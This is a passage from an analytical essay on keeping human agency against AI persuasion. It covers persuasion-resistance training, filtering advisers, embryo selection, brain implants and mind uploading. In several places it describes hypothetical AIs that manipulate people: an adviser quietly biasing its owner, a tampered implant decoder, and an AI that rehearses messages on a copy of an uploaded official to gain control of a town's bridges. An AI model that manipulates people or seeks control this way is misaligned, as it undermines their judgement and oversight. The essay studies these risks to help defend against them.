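Training is the cheapest of these methods, and some experimental evidence suggests that it works. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave 274 American adults one of two short lessons. About half watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. The others spent about 15 minutes playing LLMimic, a game in which the player acts as a language model in training. Players guessed the next word in a sentence, then imitated sample answers, then chose between pairs of answers to earn a reward. They also wrote persuasive messages about losing weight and saw how a model uses emotional appeals and personal details.

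Each participant then dealt with one of three AI persuaders. One asked for donations to Save the Children, one asked for money without giving a particular cause, and one helped people book a hotel while promoting certain hotels as "Featured". The players had 42% lower odds of doing what the AI wanted than the group that watched the video. In the video group, 32.4% of the people asked for money without a particular cause agreed to pay. If the game reduced their odds by the same proportion, about 22% would agree.

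The 95% confidence interval runs from a 1% to a 66% reduction in the odds, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The money was imaginary, and the persuaders ran on GPT-4o, an old model. Fan and colleagues tested people straight after the lesson, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts a week.

The game also made people less likely to give to charity or take the recommended hotel, so it seems to have made them more resistant to persuasion in general. Fan and colleagues saw some signs of better discernment. Among those who agreed to pay, players gave more to the charity and less to the AI with no cause than the video group did. But the game may have changed which people agreed to pay, so random assignment no longer ensures that these groups are comparable.

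It isn't clear why the game worked. Players scored higher on a questionnaire about their understanding of AI, but people with higher scores were no harder to persuade. Perhaps playing the machine just made them warier for an hour. A town could still give its whole council such a lesson at little cost, and repeat it whenever new AI persuasion methods appeared.

### A personal adviser that checks the others

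A personal AI adviser could do some of this work. It might read every message before its owner does, check the claims, point out missing evidence and warn her when somebody is trying to steer her. It wouldn't get tired, and it could become more capable as the persuaders did.

An AI adviser that only adds warnings may not achieve much. Fan and colleagues cite experiments in which labelling messages as AI-generated, or as possibly biased, didn't reliably make them less persuasive. They also report that software can detect blatant persuasion fairly easily but often misses subtle cues. An adviser that hides or rewrites messages would have a larger effect, but it would then control which messages its owner sees and what they say.

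Suppose five outside AIs each push an official's opinion by 4 points on every question, in directions that vary at random from one question to the next. The pushes partly cancel, so their typical total is 4 × √5, or about 9 points. She then installs an adviser that removes nine tenths of each push but always moves her 3 points towards spending less. She is much better off on any single question, because the typical distortion falls from about 9 points to about 3. But over 100 questions, the outside pushes would typically have averaged out to less than 1 point in either direction, while the adviser moves her an average of 3 points towards spending less. Whoever set the adviser's preferences therefore has more lasting influence over her than all five outside AIs had together.

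The official could reduce this problem by giving the AI adviser a narrow job. In the river town, it could just list every report on the bridge by date. She would then know that her human adviser had left out the ambulance figures and the treasurer's note, and she could check that both existed. This takes much less trust than letting the AI tell her what to conclude. It would work less well against an AI that can write a new report for every reader, because the list would soon be too long to be useful and a second AI would have to shorten it.

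### Choosing embryos

Genetic selection tries to improve the person rather than her tools. During in vitro fertilisation, a clinic can create several embryos, read their DNA and calculate a *polygenic score* for each, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on a trait. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score for intelligence. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains that the benefit depends on how much embryos from the same parents differ and how accurately the score predicts those differences. In its simplest form, the expected gain over an average embryo is

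$$\text{gain} = E_n \times s.$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation, among embryos from the same parents, of the part of IQ that the score can predict. *E<sub>n</sub>* is how many standard deviations above average the best of *n* embryos typically is. It rises slowly, from 0.56 for two embryos to 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

In 2014, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 11 IQ points. They assumed that *s* was 7.5 points, which would require a score that explains about half of the differences in IQ in the population, and no such score existed. *Embryo selection*, which extends their work, calculated that the genetic variants scientists commonly measure could explain about a third of those differences, which would limit the gain to 9 points. With the best score available in 2016, the gain was about 3 points.

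In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that selecting the embryo with the highest genetic score for IQ would gain about 2.5 points with the technology of the time. They also looked at large families and found that the child with the highest genetic score for height usually wasn't the tallest.

Scores have improved since then, but part of the improvement disappears when researchers test the scores on siblings. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early scores picked up variants that were common in well-off families, whose children did better for social reasons. Such variants help to distinguish between families but not between embryos from the same parents. Emily Merchant, a critic of such research quoted by UC Davis, says that the latest score for years of education explains about 15% of the differences among unrelated white Americans, about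 5% of those among siblings, and almost none among people of colour.

The table shows the formula's results under these assumptions. The last two rows assume that a score for IQ works as well as the score for education, and the last row also assumes that siblings' IQs have a correlation of 0.5.

| What the score explains | *s* | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of IQ differences in the population | 7.5 | 4.2 | 11.5 | 18.8 |
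| A third of them | 6.1 | 3.4 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 15% of them, from tests on unrelated people | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.3 | 10.3 |
| 5% of the differences between siblings | 2.4 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

A gain of 3.6 points is hard to notice in one child. Under the assumptions in the last row, a child chosen as the best of ten would have a higher IQ than a randomly chosen sibling only about 60% of the time. Buyers may not learn even this much, because experts have no agreed standard for when such scores are accurate enough to use, and little compels companies to reveal which studies they rely on (Live Science, 2026).

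Small gains matter more for the purpose Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. If a whole generation gained 3.6 points and the spread of scores stayed the same, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would roughly double, from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 340. Some of them might do important research on AI safety. But raising a whole generation's scores this way would require nearly every couple to use in vitro fertilisation, and a child from an embryo chosen today won't be 20 until about 2047.

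Gene editing could in principle raise intelligence more than choosing the best embryo two parents produce, though the child would take just as long to grow up. But thousands of variants affect intelligence, each only slightly. If every edit added a fifth of a point, a gain of 15 points would take 75 successful edits with no damage elsewhere. The scores also tend to identify stretches of DNA associated with higher intelligence without showing which variant is responsible, so many edits would probably do nothing.

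### What brain implants can read and write

Implants work in adults, so they avoid the twenty-year delay. So far, doctors have used them to restore abilities patients have lost. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control movement. When he tries to speak, electrodes in his brain record its activity and software turns it into text. Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, wrote almost two million words at an average of 56 per minute, and kept a full-time job. He rated 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct.

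Neuralink announced in October 2026 that another patient with ALS had reached 75 words per minute in his first week, with errors in 5.8% of words. 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, cautions that Neuralink hasn't published a full paper or explained whether 75 was his average or his top speed. Jin (2026), in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*, reports the company's claim that one of its users has set a record for controlling a cursor, at 11.32 bits per second, which the company considers faster than most able-bodied people. More than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's trials. According to Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, the American regulator hasn't approved the device but has allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, whose results could support a later application to sell it.

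Writing to the brain is at a much earlier stage. In October 2026, an American hospital announced that surgeons had given a third blind patient a device that stimulates the visual cortex. Its developers compare the result to looking through the holes of a kitchen colander (Laws, 2026, *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see*). Patients can't use it to read or recognise faces. As of early December 2026, Neuralink hadn't yet put its similar device in a person (zhangguanghua, 2026, *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*). Other implants interrupt epileptic seizures, ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease or give the user of a robotic arm a sense of touch, but none of these devices can put a fact or an argument into someone's mind.

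Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, doubts that it will ever be easy to write skills into a brain. A pianist's skill depends on the hands, muscles and senses she practised with, so copying her brain activity into somebody else wouldn't make that person a pianist. Brain stimulation might speed up practice. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write factual knowledge, which would matter more than skills to an official with three reports to read and time for only one.

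### Ten bits per second

Musk's plan assumes that people think much faster than they can speak or type. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that a person's throughput is only about 10 bits per second, although the senses take in at least a billion. The estimate counts only information that affects the outcome of a task. When someone types, for example, which keys she presses counts, but how hard she presses them doesn't, because that doesn't change the text. A fast typist who writes 120 words per minute hits about ten keys per second. Each letter of English carries only about one bit, because the letters before it make it easy to guess, so she produces about 10 bits per second.

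If this limit lies in the brain rather than the fingers, an implant won't remove it. *Thinking Slowly*, Caltech's account of the research, concludes that people would still communicate through a neural interface at 10 bits per second. Using the same calculation as for the typist, the man who writes 56 words per minute produces about 5 bits per second. Neuralink's record for cursor control is already slightly above 10.

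Other researchers dispute the figure or what it covers. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) cites an estimate that speech carries about 39 bits per second across 17 languages. It also reports an objection by the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, who think the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. Catching a ball, for example, takes a lot of fast computation that nobody is aware of. An implant might use that capacity to move a robotic arm very well, but this wouldn't obviously help anyone judge an argument.

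Jiang adds that the measurements can't rule out faster internal thought, because they all come from people using their ordinary bodies. But even Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, published on an implant company's website, puts human perception and behaviour below 50 bits per second. Compared with Musk's trillions, it makes little difference whether the right number is 10, 50 or 100.

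How fast people can express themselves may also be the wrong thing to improve. The official in the river town had three options, so stating her choice takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. At 10 bits per second, she could tell an AI her decision in less than a fifth of a second. Faster output would help her explain in detail what she wanted, which is the strongest part of Musk's case, but she still wouldn't see the reports her adviser left out.

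### Implants as a channel of influence

An implant that only reads the brain would still make its user easier to steer, because it would make her easier to predict. Jiang points out that as implants record more activity, they can pick up actions a person is considering, words she is preparing to say and emotions she hasn't reported. The adviser needed twenty years to learn how the official responds, but an AI with access to her implant could observe her response to each sentence and adjust the next one.

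The software also has to guess. OpenAI expects future interfaces to rely on AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. Suppose that an official is dictating a memo through an implant, and the signal from her brain makes it 60% likely that the next word is "repair" and 40% likely that it is "replace". The language model in the decoder considers "replace" four times as likely in that context. Combining the two gives "repair" a probability of

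$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.8} \approx 0.27,$$

so the decoder writes "replace". This kind of guessing makes today's speech implants accurate, and a careful user would correct the mistake. But somebody who could adjust the model could tilt thousands of memos towards new bridges, and the authors might accept some of the changes as their own words.

Jiang proposes that decoded activity should count as a person's expression only after she has confirmed it. The rule is sensible, but it conflicts with the promise of speed. If people can confirm only a few words per second, an interface can go faster only by letting the AI add words they haven't confirmed.

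Writing to the brain adds the more obvious danger. A device that produces spots of light can't change anyone's opinion of a bridge, but a device could influence judgement by changing mood. Doctors have known for years that deep-brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease can change a patient's mood or make him more impulsive. An AI that could make an official slightly more anxious while she read the inspection could influence her decision without making the report more persuasive. This is close to the case of Professor Plum, in which neuroscientists press a button that makes him reason more selfishly. The official could also find this influence harder to guard against than a persuasive message, because she can put a report down or show it to a colleague, but she can't easily tell an artificial worry from her own.

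Strict limits on the device would reduce these risks. Its makers could keep the decoder separate from any AI that gives advice, and include a physical switch that lets the user turn stimulation off. But each limit would mean less of the merging that Musk wants.

### Whether abler people are harder to steer

All these proposals assume that more capable people are harder to predict or persuade. There is little evidence for this. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, neither education nor expertise in AI made a significant difference to whether the AI persuaded someone. People who reported more experience with persuasion were easier to persuade. The sample was small, and education is only a rough guide to intelligence, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

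In theory, better judgement can make a person easier to control. Suppose a careless official closes the bridge 70% of the time after reading the inspection and keeps it open 70% of the time after reading the ambulance figures. By the measure of control used for the council member, her adviser has control of 0.70. If she learns to read more carefully and draw the conclusion each report supports, both figures might rise to 95%. Her adviser's control would then rise to 0.95, because her mistakes had made her unpredictable.

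She would gain more by learning to ask what else has been written about the bridge. If she always finds and reads both reports, it no longer matters which one he gives her, and his control by the same measure is at most 0.5, the highest score possible without making a difference. An intelligent person is probably more likely to think of asking, but a less gifted official may ask out of habit when a busy one with a very high IQ does not. A rule that officials must see every report might therefore protect a town from selective evidence better than cleverer officials would.

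Intelligence should help people resist flawed arguments more than valid ones, so it may not help much against an AI that finds valid arguments for whichever side it prefers.

### A fixed gain and an AI that keeps improving

Even if enhancement does make people harder to steer, most forms of it provide a gain only once. Suppose that human and machine ability to judge and produce arguments could be put on one scale, and that AI improves by *g* points a year. A human gain of Δ points then delays the growth of the gap by

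$$t = \frac{\Delta}{g}.$$

If AI improved by 5 IQ points a year, a human gain of 3.6 points would offset about nine months of AI progress, and Shulman and Bostrom's 11 points would offset a little over two years. Neither gain would arrive for twenty years, and by then AI would have improved by 100 points. No such scale exists, and IQ points don't measure machines well, but the formula shows that the benefit depends as much on the speed of AI progress as on the size of the human gain.

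A fixed gain in human ability could still have lasting value. People can follow many arguments that they could never have found, so above some level of ability they may be able to check an AI's reasoning however clever it becomes. Persuasion may also have a ceiling, as the sociologist Robb Willer suspects. If AI were already close to that ceiling, a modest human gain would permanently narrow the gap. Both possibilities are more plausible when an AI makes individual arguments than when it chooses which arguments people hear.

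The formula also explains why Yudkowsky and Soares combine enhancement with a halt. If *g* is zero, even slow gains add up, and a twenty-year wait matters much less. Without a halt, people would need enhancement that improves as quickly as AI does. Musk's merger would provide this only in a limited sense, because the AI in the implant could get better every year while the brain stayed much the same. More and more of the thinking would happen in the machine. Some people hope to avoid this by running the whole mind on a computer, where engineers could speed it up and improve it too.

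## Mind uploading as a way to keep human agency

*Mind uploading*, which researchers usually call *whole brain emulation*, means running a copy of a person's brain on a computer. This might help people keep up with AI, but anyone who obtained the copy could test messages on it before sending one to the person.

### How to copy a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out a plan with four main steps:

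1. Technicians preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice through an electron microscope.
2. Software lines up the images, traces every neuron and finds the *synapses*, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another.
3. Researchers work out how each cell and synapse behaves, for example how much input makes a neuron fire.
4. A computer runs the resulting model, which receives sights and sounds through a robotic or virtual body and moves that body in response.

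The slicing destroys the brain, so this method could only upload people who had died or were willing to.

To upload a mind, engineers would need to know which details of the brain matter, but not how the brain produces thoughts. Similarly, they can get an old computer game to run on a new machine by reproducing what the old chips did, even if they have no idea how the game works. The game depends on the bits in memory, but not on small differences in voltage. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has a similar level below which the details stop mattering, which they call *scale separation*, but nobody has shown that it does. If tiny molecular events often changed what a person decided, a model that left them out would soon stop behaving like that person. Most experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford guessed that a model would have to include at least the firing of individual neurons, and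 perhaps the chemistry inside them.

Even a good emulation wouldn't repeat everything the original person does, because brains are noisy. Sandberg and Bostrom require only that it behave as the person might have, given the same noise.

An emulation also differs from the digital twins that researchers make from survey answers. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It can imitate her style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was gone.

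### How far the work has got

Biologists have complete wiring diagrams only for very small animals. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, announced a map of the whole brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly, the largest brain map so far. Scanning on this scale takes a lot of work. For an earlier map of a fly's brain, one laboratory took 21 million images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). In mammals, researchers have mapped only small pieces at this level of detail:

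| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the brain | About 140,000 | About 70 million | About 86 billion |
| Largest detailed map | Whole brain | 1 cubic millimetre, published in 2025 | About 1 cubic millimetre |
| Share of the brain | All of it | About 0.2% | Less than a millionth |

The piece of mouse brain contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Researchers have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in the human piece. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

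The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Another 165-fold drop would reduce that to about $52 billion, which a rich country could afford. The brain images would take up at least 2 zettabytes, or 2 trillion gigabytes, though the best compression methods might shrink them by a factor of 128.

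Running a model of a human brain may be easier than building one. If a human neuron needed as much memory as Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for a mouse neuron, the model would fit in the memory of roughly 4,500 to 9,000 of the largest AI chips they mention. Moving signals between the chips quickly enough would be harder than storing the model, and a more detailed model would need more chips.

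The third step, working out how the cells behave, is furthest from a solution. A wiring diagram records which neurons connect, but electron microscopes reveal little about the molecules that determine how strong a connection is or when a cell fires. The diagram also leaves out the hormones and other chemicals that change how whole circuits respond, as well as the rules by which synapses change with experience. Without those rules an upload couldn't learn, so an upload of the official in the river town could read the engineers' inspection but would have forgotten it by the time she had to decide.

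Researchers could fill some of these gaps by recording living brains, but nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect coverage of large brains to remain limited for the foreseeable future, so researchers will have to infer how cells behave from their structure, which they don't yet know how to do. Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*'s 302 neurons in 1986, but models of the worm still reproduce only some of its behaviour.

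In March 2026, a start-up called Eon Systems attracted a lot of attention with a virtual fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* described it as a complete emulation of the brain in a simulated body. The fly follows a taste to some food, stops to clean virtual dust off its antennae, and then eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more limited achievement. The model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, but each neuron just adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. A real fly's brain controls its body through more than 1,000 neurons, while Eon used only a few and manually set how strongly some of them affect movement. Separate software, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs. What the virtual fly sees has almost no effect on what it does. It can't learn, and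 hunger doesn't change how it responds to food.

The model is still useful because it shows that wiring alone can reproduce part of an animal's behaviour. But a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, and an upload would have to preserve one person's memories and values as well as behaviour typical of the species. Many fly maps also leave out the connections between brain and body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a June 2026 map that includes them and suggests that local circuits control much of a fly's behaviour.

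The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that Stanford scientists plan to collect data for five years and train a model of the human brain on it, though questions remain about whether this is feasible or useful. The result would be closer to the diary model than to an upload unless it also reproduced how a particular brain generates its responses.

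### Time to read all three reports

The official had time to read only one of her adviser's three reports. If she were an upload running at 1,000 times human speed, ten minutes would feel to her like almost a week. She could read all three reports and check the engineers' calculations. She and two copies of herself could also each take one report and then argue about the reports together.

Chalmers (2014) writes in *Mind Uploading* that people who want to match machines' speed and capacity will probably have to give up their biological brains entirely. An upload could get faster with every generation of computers, and engineers might be able to improve its memory or connect it to other software much more closely than an implant could connect a brain.

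In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon applies this to the race to build AI. If one country were four years ahead of its rivals and could run uploaded researchers at 1,000 times human speed, those researchers would have 4,000 subjective years to work out how to build AI safely. They would also start with human values, which nobody knows how to give an AI reliably. Salamon adds that computers would seem to them to improve more slowly, so they would have longer to study each new AI program.

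The 4,000 years would be useful mainly for thinking. If the researchers had to train an AI for a month to test an idea, the wait would feel like 83 years to them. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about emulations, the economist Robin Hanson expects the cost of running one to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, so one upload at 1,000 times human speed would cost about as much as 1,000 at normal speed. An AI could use the same hardware, and it might get more out of it, because its designers wouldn't have to copy a brain that evolved for a different purpose. Uploads would keep pace with AI only if they could afford enough computers and used them about as efficiently.

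These plans also depend on uploads arriving early enough. In 2010, Carl Shulman inferred from Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates that emulation might be feasible by mid-century. Hanson forecast that other AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrived, so employers would need emulations for a long time. That forecast now looks wrong. The most advanced emulation of 2026 is of a fly and can't learn, while AI already persuades people better than professionals do in written conversation.

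Salamon was least certain about whether anyone could make uploads come first. More money would speed up brain scanning and neuroscience, but both could also help people build AI that works like a brain. But according to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg concluded that emulation research wouldn't necessarily help AI much, because it doesn't depend so heavily on understanding the brain's algorithms. This is plausible for scanning, but less so for filling gaps in the wiring diagram, which researchers may do by training the model until it performs well. They would then be doing ordinary AI research, and the result would be less like the person they had scanned.

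That leaves two ways for uploads to arrive in time. Governments could halt AI development, as Yudkowsky and Soares want, though the halt might have to last for decades. Or people could use a partly controlled AI to develop emulation, which Salamon mentions as a possibility. They would have to trust it to copy their minds faithfully, because they could hardly check 86 billion neurons themselves.

### Practising on a copy

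Suppose an AI is trying to persuade the official to put it in charge of the town's bridges. It has 1,000 possible messages, each with an independent 1% chance of working. If she is an ordinary person, the AI has to pick one and send it, so it has a 1% chance of succeeding. It could try again with another message, but she would remember the first and be on her guard.

If she is an upload and the AI has a copy of her, it can show the copy one message, see what she does, restore her to her saved state and show her the next. She reads every message as if it were the first. The chance that at least one of them works is

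$$1 - 0.99^{1000} \approx 0.99996.$$

The AI then sends the original a message that worked. On average, about ten of the messages would work, so the AI could choose the one that looked least suspicious. If each conversation felt to her like ten minutes, all 1,000 would take ten minutes at 1,000 times human speed.

The copy needn't know any of this is happening. She has the official's memories up to the moment of copying, and the AI controls everything she sees and hears, so as far as she can tell, she is reading her messages on an ordinary Friday. She may also be thinking very carefully and have good reasons for refusing 990 of the requests.

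Unlike a digital twin, an accurate emulation responds as the person would. An AI with a copy of an uploaded official could therefore test ways of persuading her on the copy and see what she would do, without having to understand her. This would make her much easier to steer than a biological official, unless she could prevent others from copying her.

The calculation assumes that her response to each message is fixed, and that the 1% reflects only the AI's uncertainty about which messages would work. If each message instead persuaded her on one reading in a hundred, depending on her mood, a success with the copy would be luck, and the same message would still have only a 1% chance with the original. Real people are probably somewhere in between. A message that worked on the copy might, for example, have an 80% chance of working on the original. The AI could improve those odds by testing its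 best messages on the copy a hundred times each and sending the most reliable one.

The messages also have to differ from one another. If they were variations on only ten arguments, and all the versions of an argument worked or failed together, the chance of finding a working message would fall to about 10%. If the official wouldn't hand over the bridges for any reason, the AI could search forever without success. The official must also still be in roughly the same state as her copy when she gets the message. A copy from last year wouldn't know that she quarreled with her adviser this morning.

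She could defend herself by never agreeing to an important request before talking to a particular colleague. The AI would then need a copy or good imitation of the colleague too. But an AI that knew about her rule could look for requests that didn't seem important enough to trigger it. She could also post a note to a public blockchain, a shared record that is hard to forge, and wait for strangers to add later entries. If none appeared, she might be a copy in a simulation. This check would help her notice if someone had been simulating her for months, but it would be too slow to use before reading every message.

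### The owner of the computer

An uploaded person's mind runs on a computer, so protecting her thinking depends on that computer's security. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that the danger of emulation depends heavily on whether defenders or attackers have the advantage in computer security. They expect emulation to be comparatively safe if people can protect their computing power from theft, but think uploads could upset the balance of power between countries if computing power is easy to steal.

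Eckersley and Sandberg also thought uploads would be safer if they arrived early, while computers were slow, because they would then affect the world more gradually. Computers have become much faster since 2014, so an upload that arrived now could be copied and accelerated more abruptly than they hoped. They tentatively favoured open research and software, but only if people could secure the computers that run uploads. If those computers were insecure, openness might help attackers more.

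Hanson expects most ems to fear mind theft because it could lead to torture, slavery or the exposure of their secrets. A thief who got the official's password for the bridge controls from a copy, for example, wouldn't need to persuade the original of anything. Hanson also thinks ems could read the surface of one another's minds by putting matching parts of their brains into the same state. Two friends might enjoy this, but an interrogator could also use it.

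Even a lawful owner of the computer could pause an upload, slow her down or change her without asking. Gizmodo points out that an emulation without legal rights could be open to destructive editing. An owner who never interfered would still have the power to do so, like Pettit's kind master. Owning the computer herself would help, provided she could also protect its power supply and software.

Emulation is attractive because nobody needs to understand a brain to copy it, but without that understanding, editing the copy would be difficult. Hanson therefore expects people to make only limited changes to ems. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a way to improve them by trial and error. Somebody makes thousands of copies, changes each a little, keeps those that perform best and deletes the others. Most of the changes would probably leave the copies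 impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more capable. This is a grim way to keep up with AI, and it selects for performance rather than for what the original person valued. Salamon warns that edited brains could quickly become inhuman.

Competition might force uploads to accept such changes. Hanson told Gizmodo that someone could train one upload as a lawyer and then make a billion copies. If copying is that cheap, wages should fall until they barely cover the rent of a computer. Shulman imagines an employer who saves an uploaded worker's state when she is most alert, runs a copy for an hour and then deletes that copy. Doing this repeatedly might multiply her output several times. An upload who refused to let anyone delete her copies might be unable to pay for her computer, so the uploads who kept pace with AI would be those who had stopped caring about their own survival.

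Governments could use the same techniques. Shulman describes testing copies in staged situations until their loyalties are clear, then filling an army, a civil service and a police force with copies of the most loyal one. Frequent resets would prevent the copies from changing their minds, and every resident could have an overseer who never got tired. Shulman notes that rival countries could use joint teams of trusted copies to check that neither was breaking a treaty, and that such a system could enforce a liberal constitution as well as a permanent dictatorship. Either way, the residents would depend on the values of whoever had chosen the original, with no hope that the police might refuse an order.

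### Whose agency it would be

The case for uploading as a way to keep human agency assumes that the upload is the person whose brain was scanned, or at least someone who can exercise agency on her behalf. Chalmers separates the question of whether an upload would be conscious from the question of whether it would be the same person.

To consider whether an upload would be conscious, he imagines replacing a woman's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that do the same job. She would go on behaving normally and saying she was conscious. He finds it hard to believe that her consciousness would vanish when one particular neuron was replaced, or fade without her noticing, so he thinks it would probably remain. People who think only living tissue can be conscious reject this conclusion. If they are right, uploads might steer the future very capably without being conscious or caring how it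 turned out.

Chalmers is less sure about identity. Suppose a machine scans a man called Dave without harming him and starts a digital copy. Most people would say that the biological man is still Dave and the copy is someone else. It is then hard to see why the copy would be Dave if the scan had destroyed his brain. One answer is that a person survives as whoever continues him most closely, though this makes Dave's survival depend on whether somebody else exists. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive uploading, but he would hesitate to try it. In a 2009 survey, philosophers considered a similar case in which a machine destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. Slightly more of them thought that the person survived than that she died.

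If the upload is somebody else, the official passes her agency to a successor who shares her memories and her concern for safety, rather than keeping it herself. That might satisfy someone who mainly wants the future to reflect human values, but not someone who wants to go on making her own decisions, because she would have died in the process.

Copying also makes it unclear how much say each person should have. Suppose a member of the 101-seat council makes 100 copies of herself and each copy gets a vote. She and her copies could outvote the other 100 members on every question about the bridge, and an AI that found one message that persuaded her and her copies would have a majority.
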